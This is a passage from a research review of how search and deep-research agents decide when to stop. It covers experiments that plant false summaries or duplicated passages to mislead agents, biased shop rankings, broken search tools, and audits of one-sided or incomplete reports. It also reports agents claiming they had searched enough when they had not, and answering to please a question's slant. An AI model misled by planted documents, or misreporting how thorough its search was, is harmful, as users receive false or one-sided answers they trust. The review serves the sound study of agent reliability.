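| None | 12 of 100 | 84.0% |
| The false claim comes from an anonymous forum post | 35 of 100 | 54.3% |
| The false claim comes from an official audit report | 12 of 100 | 82.7% |
| A report stating the right answer replaces one chain of records | 63 of 100 | 35.8% |
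| The agent receives all the records at once and doesn't search | 91 of 100 | 8.0% |
| General instruction to verify | 28 of 100 | 69.1% |
| Warning about summaries | 67 of 100 | 19.8% |
| Requirement to cite two records | 64 of 100 | 21.0% |

GPT-5.4 accepted the false claim less often when it came from an anonymous, hedged forum post, but still did so on more than half of the tasks it had solved. The agent retrieved the claim in at least 94 of 100 runs whatever the source, so the lower acceptance rate was not due to the forum post being harder to find. Deferring to an official audit report is easier to defend than deferring to such a post, at least until the agent has seen records that contradict the report.

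Adding a true report that states the right answer made the biggest difference of any change that kept the search and the original instructions. The agent could then find two documents that stated different answers, and it got 63 tasks right. It seems to give much more weight to a stated conclusion than to records it would have to interpret itself. But it still gave the false answer to 29 of the 81 tasks it had originally solved.

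When GPT-5.4 received all the records at once, it solved every task when the false document was left out and 91 when it was included. Those 91 must include at least 59 of the 68 tasks that had switched. So the model can usually answer correctly despite the false claim when it is given the evidence. This test removes the need to decide when to stop, but it also makes reading easier, because the agent doesn't have to pick out the relevant records from unrelated search results.

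### Telling the agent to verify

The last three rows of the table are instructions that Nie and colleagues added to the end of the prompt. The general instruction told the agent to make sure the retrieved documents supported its answer, and to keep searching "rather than stopping at the first plausible answer". Although this instruction describes the fault, it raised the number of right answers only from 12 to 28. One likely reason is that the false document supports the false answer, so an agent that checks for a supporting document will find one.

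The other two instructions described the trap, and both raised the score to about two-thirds. One warned the agent that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told it to check any such answer against individual records and trust the records if they disagreed. The other required it to cite at least two independent records, not counting summaries.

Whoever wrote these prompts knew that the false document would be a summary and that reliable records existed, but a user who asks whether magnesium improves sleep wouldn't know either of these things. For medical questions, a summary may well be better evidence than individual records, since a good review combines many trials. The results show that GPT-5.4 could check much more than it did by default, but they don't provide a prompt that would work on any question.

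### Why a larger budget doesn't help

Nie and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of the problem. Suppose an agent has read a false claim and has not yet found anything that refutes it. Let $r$ be the probability that it finds a refutation before it stops. Let $\delta_0$ be the probability that it gives the false answer if it doesn't find one, and $\delta_1$ the probability that it does so even after finding one. The overall probability of the false answer is then

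$$d = (1 - r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1$$

The $\delta_0$ term covers agents that stop too early, and the $\delta_1$ term covers agents that fail to use what they have found.

In the simplest case, refuting the claim takes $m$ checks, and each search completes one of them. Before each search the agent stops with probability $s$ and gives the false answer. If it completes all the checks, it always answers correctly, so $\delta_0 = 1$ and $\delta_1 = 0$. The chance that it never stops early is $(1-s)^m$, which gives

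$$d = 1 - (1 - s)^m$$

In the supplier task, the agent might make three checks: look up Orison's vendor code, find its shipments, and compare their due and arrival times. If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each check, it gives the false answer 49% of the time. With five checks, that rises to 67%.

| Chance of stopping before each check | 1 check | 3 checks | 5 checks | 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
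| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

The formula does not include the search budget. As long as the budget covers the $m$ checks, raising it has no effect, because the agent stops before using the extra searches. In the experiment, runs could last 100 rounds, but GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches, so the limit rarely ended a run.

Real searches sometimes find nothing useful, which makes matters worse. If each search completes a check with probability $p$, then even with an unlimited budget the chance of finishing all $m$ checks can be as low as

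$$\left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s + (1-s)\,p}\right)^m$$

With $s = 0.2$, $m = 5$ and half of the searches useful, this is 13%, so the agent could give the false answer up to 87% of the time.

In this model, an agent can have a perfect record in ordinary tests and still fail badly here if it stops early only after reading a document that states an answer. The ordinary test contains no such document, so the weakness never shows. But Nie and colleagues did not estimate $s$ or $m$ for any real agent, so the 67% is an illustration, not a prediction. The simple version also can't produce a case like Rook Machining, where the agent had found the refutation and ignored it, because that requires a $\delta_1$ above zero.

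### How often do agents answer without good evidence?

*DRNoise* tampers with documents to mislead agents, so it can't show how often agents stop too early when the documents are unaltered. Shao, Lin and colleagues measured this on seven ordinary question sets in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025). Their method, SeekBench, labels the evidence at each turn of a run. The evidence scores one point if it is clear, meaning it is about one subject and easy to interpret, and another if it is sufficient to answer the query. Evidence with two points is rated good, with one point partial, and with none poor.

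Three experts labelled 190 trajectories to develop the method. GPT-4.1-mini, which agreed with the experts fairly well, then labelled 28,493. All the agents were versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Four were trained with reinforcement learning, which here rewarded searches that ended in a right answer.

| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but gave no answer |
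|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Base model with worked examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

Among the trained agents, DeepResearcher answered without good evidence in 46.1% of its runs and Search-R1 in 22.6%, but Search-R1 also failed to answer in 18.7% of runs despite having good evidence.

Shao and colleagues combine both kinds of mistake in a calibration error. Let $E$ be the evidence score, and let $\pi^*(k)$ be what an ideal agent does at score $k$: it answers if $k = 2$ and otherwise keeps searching, so $\pi^*(2) = 1$ and $\pi^*(0) = \pi^*(1) = 0$. For a single run,

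$$\text{CE} = \sum_{k=0}^{2} P(E = k)\,\bigl|\,P(\text{answer} \mid E = k) - \pi^*(k)\,\bigr|$$

Calibration error averaged 0.329 over all runs for the base model and 0.309 for the trained agents. The difference is small, even though the trained agents answered without good evidence much less often, because the error also rises when an agent delays answering after it has good evidence. Suppose an agent has poor, partial, good and good evidence over four turns and answers on the fourth. Its error is 0.25, because it could have answered a turn earlier. An agent that has poor evidence for three turns and then answers with partial evidence also scores 0.25. The first column of the table is therefore a better measure of premature stopping than the calibration error.

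Even that column may understate the problem, because the judging model decided whether the results were sufficient for the agent's search query, which may cover only part of the user's question. For example, if the user asks where a film's director was born, a page that names the director is good evidence for the query "who directed it" but doesn't answer the question. This may help explain why the trained agents were right only 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence. Without good evidence, they were right 8.4% of the time.

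Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DOGBENCH*, cite SeekBench for a higher figure, saying that the trained agents answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. That figure appears in the 2025 version of SeekBench, in an appendix on the timing of answers, but it conflicts with the 35.3% in the main results. The two should match, because answering ends the run, so an agent that answers before it has good evidence never gets any. The 76.5% may refer only to runs that ended in an answer, but Shao and colleagues don't say so. The abstract of the version published in 2026 gives neither figure. The 35.3% is the better one to use because it comes with a definition.

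### Page 1 of 88

Stronger models also stop early when they shop. Li, Epperson and colleagues (*CAVEAT*, 2026) built simulated online shops and sent agents to buy the one product that best met a user's request, such as the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements. Each shop had a neutral version and a version that promoted the shop's preferred products through common sales methods, such as sponsored slots and biased rankings, but never misstated a fact. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral shops and 17.3% of runs in the promotional ones.

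The hardest tasks have 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason at length, bought the best product in 90% of runs in the neutral shop and in none of the 50 runs in the shop with the biased ranking. In all 50 of those runs, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the basic requirements. Li and colleagues call this premature search closure. The comparison doesn't prove that the agent searched less than it would have in a neutral shop, because the biased ranking also moved the best product further back. But the user had asked for the best product, and the agent couldn't identify it among 2,112 from one page of promoted items.

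In another test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top and left everything else the same. In its normal place, agents had looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Most of the increase in purchases therefore came from how agents treated a product they would have seen anyway. Xiao and Yu similarly found that a misleading document does more harm at the top of the results. Agents often wrote that they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product, so these statements were poor evidence that they had.

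More reasoning helped in smaller shops. With about 70 products per task and all the sales methods switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at its low reasoning setting and 90% at its high one. But the same high setting failed all 50 times in the large shop, so the extra reasoning did not reliably make the agent go to the next page.

Liu and colleagues found similar behaviour in agents that update software documentation. They looked for the causes of mistakes in 1,267 attempts, allowing several causes per attempt. In 30.1%, the agent stopped searching after finding the first page that plausibly needed a change, and missed others. In 33.1%, it never looked at the decisive evidence and made an assumption instead. These attempts were not noticeably shorter than others; an agent can stop investigating early and then spend a long time writing.

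The evidence on newer models is thin. The controls and search-length figures in *DRNoise* come only from GPT-5.4, and Nie and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 or any Anthropic model. SeekBench covers only agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, and the documentation agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but shopping and updating documentation are different tasks from answering a research question. None of these studies covers the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

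### Stopping too soon, or ignoring what was found?

The best evidence that agents stop searching once they find a stated answer comes from an experiment in *EchoSpec*. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) gave agents questions that take several steps to answer from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They added short passages that repeated one answer, sometimes the true one, in different words without supporting it, and left the passage with the real evidence in the collection. A single passage with a false answer overturned 29–48% of the answers that agents had got right, and eight overturned 58–66%.

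Search-R1 normally made 2.49 searches per question. With eight added passages it made about 1.9, whether they repeated the true answer or a false one. So the agent stopped because a passage contained an answer, not because the evidence was good or the false answer was especially convincing. This could also explain why Search-R1 did well in SeekBench, since searching until a passage states an answer works well in a clean collection, though not in one full of copies.

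Yang and colleagues also report whether each agent retrieved the real evidence. With eight false passages, Qwen2.5-7B retrieved it for only 20.1% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. It switched to the false answer on 30.8% of the questions where it retrieved the real evidence and 69.7% of those where it didn't. About nine in ten switches therefore happened in runs that never retrieved the real evidence. The gap probably exaggerates how much finding the evidence helps, because the questions where the agent found it may have been easier.

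Agents missed the evidence partly because they stopped early, but also because copies of the false answer crowded it out of their search results. Each search returned three passages, so eight copies could take up all but one of the results from three searches. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to keep going, it averaged 3.18 searches and still switched to the false answer 55.5% of the time, compared with about two-thirds when it could stop freely. Repeating a query will only find more copies, so an agent has to search for something different, such as the person or place that links the question to its answer.

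These are small models with a limit of four searches. For GPT-5.4 on *DRNoise*, the split is less clear. The agent switched to the false answer on 68 tasks. On 58 of them it lacked a complete chain of records, which fits an agent that stopped too early. On the other ten, or 15%, it had a complete chain and didn't use it properly. That 15% is a minimum, because rejecting a false claim takes fewer records than finding the right answer. At Brookmere, for example, one line about a battery was enough by itself to rule out the planted answer. Nobody has counted how many of the 58 runs contained a line like that.

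Early stopping is probably the larger fault in these experiments, but fixing it would not be enough. The agent that chose Rook Machining had already retrieved the record of the late delivery twice. *LiveBrowseComp* likewise found that agents often failed to use evidence for the right answer after retrieving it, in searches with no planted false documents. Forcing another search can help only if the agent reads the result and reconsiders its answer.

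## Why do agents also keep searching when they should stop?

A false document made GPT-5.4 stop searching early on *DRNoise*, but agents search far too long on other questions. Liu and Zhu tested six agents, and the one that searched the most was the least accurate, while the one that searched the least had the highest accuracy.

| Agent | Right answers | Answer documents found | Median searches | Median text in context (thousands of tokens) | Runs that ended without an answer |
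|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 86 | 12.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 84 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 66 | 1.3% |
| Deepseek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 72 | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 68 | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 52 | 9.8% |

The recall figures rely on human labels. The average question has 6.1 relevant documents, including 2.9 answer documents, which contain enough to work out the answer.

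Across the six agents, accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of relevant documents found in the first 25 searches, but only 0.16 with the mean amount of text in context. The second correlation becomes about −0.8 when calculated with the medians in the table, so agents that typically took in more text tended to do worse.

Six agents are too few to prove much, but the pattern also holds within questions. On the 366 questions where only some agents found an answer document, those that found one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Where agents disagreed about the answer, the ones that were right had made 14 fewer searches on average. Liu and Zhu found a similar pattern with four agents on the open web. Accuracy was closely related to the quality of the evidence but had little relation to the number of calls.

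Long runs are at least partly a result of failure, because an agent has a reason to keep searching until it finds the answer. Searching less therefore wouldn't necessarily make an agent more accurate.

### Where the extra searches go

Agents find most of their evidence early in a run. By the 25th search, they had found 47–70% of the relevant documents, about half of those in the first five searches. Depending on the agent, 78–94% of searches added no new relevant document. Much of that is unavoidable, because if a question has six relevant documents, at most six searches can add a new one, however long the run. A search that finds nothing can still help by ruling out a candidate.

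Wrong runs differed from right ones mostly in how long they kept searching after finding their last new relevant document. They found that document only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later than right runs, but then continued for 3.0 to 6.1 times as long. The median gpt-oss-120b run made 19 more searches after its last useful one, while the median GLM 5.1 run made one.

Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would keep 86–92% of an agent's right answers, depending on the agent, and a limit of 40 would keep at least 97%. Both estimates assume that an agent would give the same answer if the harness cut it off.

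In every agent except Kimi K2.6, most failures (52–64%) were retrieval gaps, meaning the agent never found an answer document. The published rates also imply that about 62% of Tongyi's unanswered runs and 68% of Kimi's never found one. Stopping these runs earlier would have saved time but rarely produced a right answer.

In more than half of the retrieval gaps, the agent found no relevant documents, so it was probably looking in the wrong place from the start. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) likewise traces about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, the open-web original of BrowseComp-Plus, to the stage where the agent chooses a direction. In one of Liu and Zhu's examples, Kimi had to identify the author of an article from a chain of clues. It made 90 searches, guessing at a video game ("Animal Crossing") and a life skill ("patience"), and never found the author, while GLM 5.1 solved the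 same question in 37 searches.

Liu and Zhu call this persistence "rational continuation" because the agent still lacks the answer. That is a fair defence of the early searches, but after each failed search, a sensible searcher should think the next one is less likely to succeed.

The defence is weaker for utilization gaps, where the agent had already found at least one answer document. In 71% of Kimi's utilization gaps, Kimi had found every answer document. Across agents, 58–74% of the searches made after finding the first answer document added no new evidence.

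### Searching past the answer

In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could already answer before they stopped searching, which a count of documents can't show. At each step, they copied the run and asked the copy for an answer. Most of the seven agents were nearly as accurate after several steps as at the end. In one run, the answer was available at step 8, but the agent continued to step 23. However, two agents kept improving throughout, and another tended to stop too early. An outside controller reduced the number of searches for six of the seven agents, and accuracy rose by three points on average.

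Some questions have no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,188 questions for *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, half of them unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" The right response to these is to point out the problem or decline to answer. Giving nine models a search tool raised their accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they handled correctly from 54.7% to 47.7%.

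As Xie and colleagues allowed OpenAI's o4-mini more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, while its handling of unanswerable ones kept getting worse. They also measured the resources used per right response, counting one unit for every token the model wrote, a quarter for every token it read and 500 for every search. This figure rose steadily because the model kept running searches that no longer helped.

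One likely reason is that documents seldom state that something is unknown or that a question makes no sense. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions did so. A model responded correctly 89–99% of the time when all the evidence it retrieved was of this kind, but only 16–20% of the time when all of it appeared to support an answer. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model may take the lack of an answer as a sign that it hasn't searched hard enough.

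### The same query again

*Deep Research - When to Persist and When to Adapt?* (FutureSearch, 2025) describes a run in which Perplexity's research tool tried variants of "UK excess deaths per million 2023" six times and kept finding the same four or five sources. The figure was in an interactive chart that the tool never managed to read. Persistence helped on a question about the origin of a statistic, where Perplexity's tool found the source after OpenAI's had given up. Both examples are anecdotes about early products.

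Liu and Zhu found that agents rarely issued two near-identical queries in a row. Such pairs made up 5.0% of gpt-oss-120b's consecutive query pairs and at most 1.5% of the other agents', after a correction for malformed calls. But Liu and Zhu counted two queries as near-identical only if their word overlap was at least 85%. Changing one word of a five-word query reduces the overlap to 67%, so the test would miss many variants like Perplexity's.

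Agents may repeat themselves partly because they lose track of what they have done. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted tool calls that exactly repeated an earlier call and returned the same result, mainly in puzzle-like tasks that require many calls. Qwen3-8B made at least one such repeat in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history. That share rose to 57.3% when the harness replaced older steps with summaries, as many harnesses do in long runs. Deleting the record of the latest call raised the chance of an immediate repeat from 3.3% to 48.8%.

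Forgetting can't fully explain the repeated calls, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries the model repeated, word for word, a call that was still in its context. Runs with repeats also failed more often. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of runs with repeats failed, compared with 12% of runs without them, although difficult tasks could cause both the repeats and the failures.

### A search tool that has stopped working

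An agent that searches for too long may not realise that its search is failing, or it may realise and continue anyway. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) distinguished these possibilities by deliberately breaking the search tool.

Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts needed to answer it. The agent had eight actions, including giving its answer. When the search tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection, which was almost always useless. The tool worked throughout in some runs and failed throughout in others. In the rest, it recovered after one, two or three failures, or failed from the third result onwards. An agent would therefore do badly if it always gave up at once or never gave up.

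After each result, Zhang and colleagues copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful or useless, so that asking could not influence the original run. When the tool failed throughout, every model whose judgements they recorded called the results useless 97–100% of the time. The models other than Qwen2.5-7B and Search-R1 could also recognise useful results, calling a paragraph with a needed fact useful 77–98% of the time when it first appeared.

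The agents rarely stopped searching after judging their results useless. After calling five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the questions, and searched until they ran out of actions on the rest. Qwen3-8B answered one of 292 questions. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 called every result irrelevant and recalled a fact that pointed to the answer, but kept searching until it had used up its budget.

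The agents' own estimates of success don't explain the extra searching either. Zhang and colleagues asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they kept searching and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B did so at 267 of 2,443.

*From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that agents judge search results less objectively when they wrote the query themselves. The researchers showed models irrelevant results, presented either as the outcome of the model's own search or as outside information. Almost all the models were about 15–30% better at rejecting the results when they were presented as outside information.

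However, *From Inertia to Objectivity* measured whether the model opened a page or searched again, not how it judged the results. In the broken-tool experiment, models judged results from their own queries and were nearly always right. Writing the query may therefore affect what a model does more than what it concludes. Real search results are also harder to judge than unrelated paragraphs. When Zhang and colleagues used paragraphs that were on topic but useless, the share that models called useless fell to 84–97%.

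### Stopping on the evidence or by the clock

An agent that answers after five useless results may be responding to them, or it may always answer at that point. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with a time-matched contrast, which compares different histories at the same step. Let $t$ be the number of results so far and $s$ the number of results in a row, up to the latest, that the agent has called useless. Then

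$$\Delta = \sum_{t=3}^{6} w_t\,\bigl[P(\text{answer} \mid t,\ s = t) - P(\text{answer} \mid t,\ 1 \le s \le t-2)\bigr]$$

The first probability is for runs in which every result was useless. The second is for runs in which the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and are larger for steps with many runs of both kinds.

$\Delta$ is zero if an agent always answers after its fifth result, because the two probabilities are then equal at every step, and positive if it answers only after five useless results in a row. In the four open models without special instructions, $\Delta$ was between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative value can be reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful has more to base an answer on. But in a separate analysis that allowed for this, each additional useless result made the three smallest models one or two percentage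 points less likely to answer.

The table shows how often these four models succeeded when Zhang and colleagues gave them more information or took the decision away from them. Success is averaged across the models and the six patterns of tool failure.

| Change | $\Delta$, lowest to highest | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 to −0.02 | 35% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 to +0.01 | 36% |
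| Budget stated, with a countdown | −0.20 to 0.00 | 42% |
| Budget stated, with a price for each search | −0.19 to +0.09 | 42% |
| Stopping rule stated in the prompt | −0.31 to +0.09 | 36% |
| Stopping rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 to +0.37 | 40% |
| Enforced rule and stated budget | +0.19 to +0.27 | 44% |

The prompts had more effect on when agents stopped than on what they responded to. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to answer from memory, it often gave up too soon. If the tool was set to recover after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions. A reasoning mode had a similar effect on Qwen3-32B.

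Telling agents their action budget raised their success rate, but mostly by making them answer at the deadline. With a failing tool, the three smallest models gave 51–79% of their answers on the last possible action. When the budget doubled to 16 actions, they typically waited until the sixteenth, made about twice as many calls and did no better. Even when shown a running count of the results they had called useless, these models did not use it to decide when to stop.

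### What happens when the harness decides

Under the enforced rule, the harness removes every action except answering once the agent has labeled five results in a row useless. Maxwell and colleagues tested similar frustration rules for deciding when to abandon a query, but here the rule ends the whole search. The rule guarantees a positive $\Delta$, so the test is whether agents do better. Success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and doubling the budget no longer delayed the answers. The main results held on 300 new questions and in a fact-checking task.

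Part of the gain comes from just making agents answer. In a control condition, the rule used "useless" judgements that were as frequent as the model's but randomly timed. The real rule beat this control by only 1.1 to 2.9 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the timing of the model's judgements accounts for about a quarter of the 4.5-point gain. Stating the budget helped that model far more, raising its success rate from 19.2% to 32.8%, compared with 23.7% under the enforced rule.

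The rule also hurts performance if the tool recovers just after the agent has to give up. When the tool recovered after five failures, the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 21 points and Qwen3-32B's by 14. Reviewers who stop reading after a run of irrelevant documents face the same risk. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold would need tuning for real tools.

Their scoring also favours guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than no answer. When the harness forced Haiku to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Many users would rather hear that the search had failed than get a wrong answer.

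Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence. Even so, it ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where it had called five results in a row useless in a separate run. Enforcing the rule raised its success rate with a failing tool from 40% to 51%, but its smaller gain across all six patterns could be due to chance.

### One account of both faults

The same agent can stop too early in some cases and search too long in others. In the *EchoSpec* experiment, Search-R1 made fewer searches when added passages stated an answer, whether or not that answer was true. When Zhang and colleagues gave Search-R1 a broken tool, it used up its whole budget on 45% of questions and answered from memory after one or two searches on another 27%.

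*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that Search-R1 searches both when it doesn't need to and when it should, but not reliably enough. It could have answered correctly from memory in 27.7% of the steps where it searched, and it made errors in 34% of the steps where it didn't. Both figures are imperfect measures, because checking a remembered fact can be worthwhile and an error made without searching may be a mistake in reasoning.

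*MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats stopping too early and searching too long as one mismatch between a model's belief that it can answer and its decision to search or answer. The findings on research agents suggest a slightly different account, in which stopping depends only weakly on whether the evidence settles the question. An agent tends to stop when it finds a document that states an answer, even if the answer has little support. If it finds no such document, it tends to keep searching until it runs out of budget or reaches a stated deadline, even when it is unlikely to find an answer. This would explain why a single false document can cut a search short, while unanswerable questions and broken tools keep agents searching.

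The evidence agents have found only weakly affects when they stop. GLM 5.1 usually ran one more search after its last useful one, then stopped. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), withholding a decisive record made agents 37–45 percentage points less likely to act in 43 tasks that did not involve web search, but they still acted in about half of the runs without it. *CaRT* (2025) reports that models gathering information for a medical diagnosis also stop too early or too late. Liu and colleagues cite it as showing that models may decide when to stop by the number of turns instead of checking for a decisive fact.

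None of these studies tests the account directly. A direct test would give one agent the same questions and vary, at the same step, whether a document states an answer and whether the evidence is sufficient. *DRNoise* added stated answers but did not compare agents at the same step. Zhang and colleagues did, but they planted no false answers, and most of their evidence comes from small models with eight actions and ten paragraphs to search. Liu and Zhu studied much longer searches but did not control what the agents found. It is also unclear whether agents would judge results as accurately on the open web, where a failing search often returns outdated or only partly relevant pages.

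## Are the reports that users receive one-sided or incomplete?

Many reports are one-sided or incomplete. In an August 2025 audit, five of six deep-research products gave one-sided reports on more than half of the debate questions. In a January 2026 test, the best agent answered only two-thirds of the questions exactly right, and many of those questions asked for a complete list. Chatbots do better when a question contains a false claim, which they usually correct. These results all come from deployed products and commercial models, whereas most of the experiments with planted documents and broken tools used researcher-built harnesses.

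### One-sided answers to leading questions

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to public AI search and deep-research products through their ordinary web pages. The set included 168 leading questions on disputed topics from the debate website ProCon, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, but its results date from August 27, 2025.

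GPT-5 split each answer into statements and labelled each statement as agreeing with the slant of the question, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side. GPT-5 also rated how confident the language was from 1 to 5, and a one-sided answer rated 5 counted as overconfident.

| Product | One-sided, ordinary search | One-sided, deep research | Overconfident, ordinary search | Overconfident, deep research |
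|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | 90.4% | – | 70.7% | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 69.7% | 54.7% | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| Perplexity | 83.4% | 63.1% | 81.6% | 5.6% |
| You.com | 51.6% | 63.1% | 19.4% | 19.6% |
| Microsoft (Bing, Copilot Think Deeper) | 48.7% | 94.8% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Google Gemini | – | 80.1% | – | 11.2% |

Deep-research modes gave one-sided answers less often at OpenAI and Perplexity, but more often at You.com and Microsoft. GPT-5 is the cleanest comparison because both modes use the same model. Its deep-research mode gave one-sided answers less often but was only slightly less overconfident. OpenAI's large drop in overconfidence therefore came with the change from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, not with deep research.

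A sixth deep-research product, You.com's ARI, listed about 199 sources per answer and gave no one-sided answers. This result is hard to interpret because the paper gives ARI's overconfidence as "N/A", although a product with no one-sided answers can't have any overconfident ones under the paper's definition.

GPT-5's deep-research mode argued mostly for a ban when asked "why should we ban bottled water?" and mostly against one when asked "why should we not ban bottled water?" Venkit and colleagues see this as sycophancy, but both questions ask for reasons on one side, and some users will want only those.

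The score also counts an answer as one-sided whether it goes along with the slant of the question, flatly rejects it, or makes only neutral statements. Copilot Think Deeper's answers may be examples of the last kind, since they were one-sided on 94.8% of debate questions but never overconfident, and only 13.2% of their statements were relevant to the question.

Length matters too, because a single opposing statement makes an answer two-sided. GPT-5's deep-research reports averaged 142 statements, and Copilot's averaged 37. If each statement had an independent 1% chance of opposing an otherwise one-sided answer, 24% of 142-statement answers would remain one-sided, compared with 69% of 37-statement answers. Length can't explain all the differences, because Bing's ordinary answers were the shortest but among the least one-sided.

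The audit also checked citations. Let $C_{ij} = 1$ if statement $i$ cites source $j$, and $F_{ij} = 1$ if source $j$ really supports statement $i$. Then

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}$$

Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations that point to a source supporting the cited statement, so an answer with four supporting citations out of seven scores 4/7. Among the deep-research products, accuracy ranged from 39% for ARI to 79% for GPT-5. The share of relevant statements unsupported by any listed source ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity.

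These support figures should be treated with caution. GPT-5's judgements of support correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62). Also, for three of the seven systems in the deep-research table, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although the definitions give no reason to expect this.

### Lists with missing items

Unlike a debate question, a question that asks for a list has a complete answer to compare a report with. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions with known answers. One asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

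If $S$ is the set of answers the agent gives and $G$ the set of right ones, then

$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, falls when the agent includes wrong items, and recall, $R$, falls when it omits correct ones. Suppose the correct list has ten countries. An agent that names only eight of them scores an $F_1$ of 0.89, and one that names all ten plus two wrong ones scores 0.91. Neither answer is fully correct, because the agent's list must match the correct list exactly ($S = G$).

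| Agent | Exactly right | Some right items missing | All right items, plus wrong ones | Nothing right | Average $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 20.8% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 20.1% | 66.5 |
| o4 Mini Deep Research | 40.4% | 27.7% | 7.8% | 24.2% | 61.8 |

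The paper does not list the share of responses with missing items, but subtracting the other three categories from the total gives it. That share understates how often lists are incomplete, because some of the 900 questions have a single answer and can't be partly right. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

Gupta and colleagues argue that agents need a rule for judging when a list is complete. The web gives no signal that the last item has been found, so an agent has to distinguish items it has not found yet from items that do not exist. An agent that stops too soon misses obscure items, and one that doesn't recognise a complete list may add wrong ones.

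However, *DeepSearchQA* grades only the final answer, so it can't show how many of the missing items were due to early stopping. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 Pro clearly stopped early. It found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold the data it needed, couldn't open it and gave up, while Gemini Deep Research tried other sources and got part of the answer. Another example, which the paper labels a stopping failure, looks more like a failure to filter, because GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but didn't remove those who had held a certain professorship.

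Incomplete searching appears to be a large part of the problem. Java et al. (2026), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, examined agents' reasoning traces and found that the agents covered only about half of the necessary search queries.

### Where the errors begin

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) followed six agents from plan to report. They reconstructed each run from what the product displayed, then split the user's request into separate conditions, the plans into actions and the summaries into claims. Of the 100 questions in their test set, DeepHalluBench, they chose 75 because two other agents had done badly on them, and altered the other 25 so that no answer exists. The error rates are therefore higher than in ordinary use.

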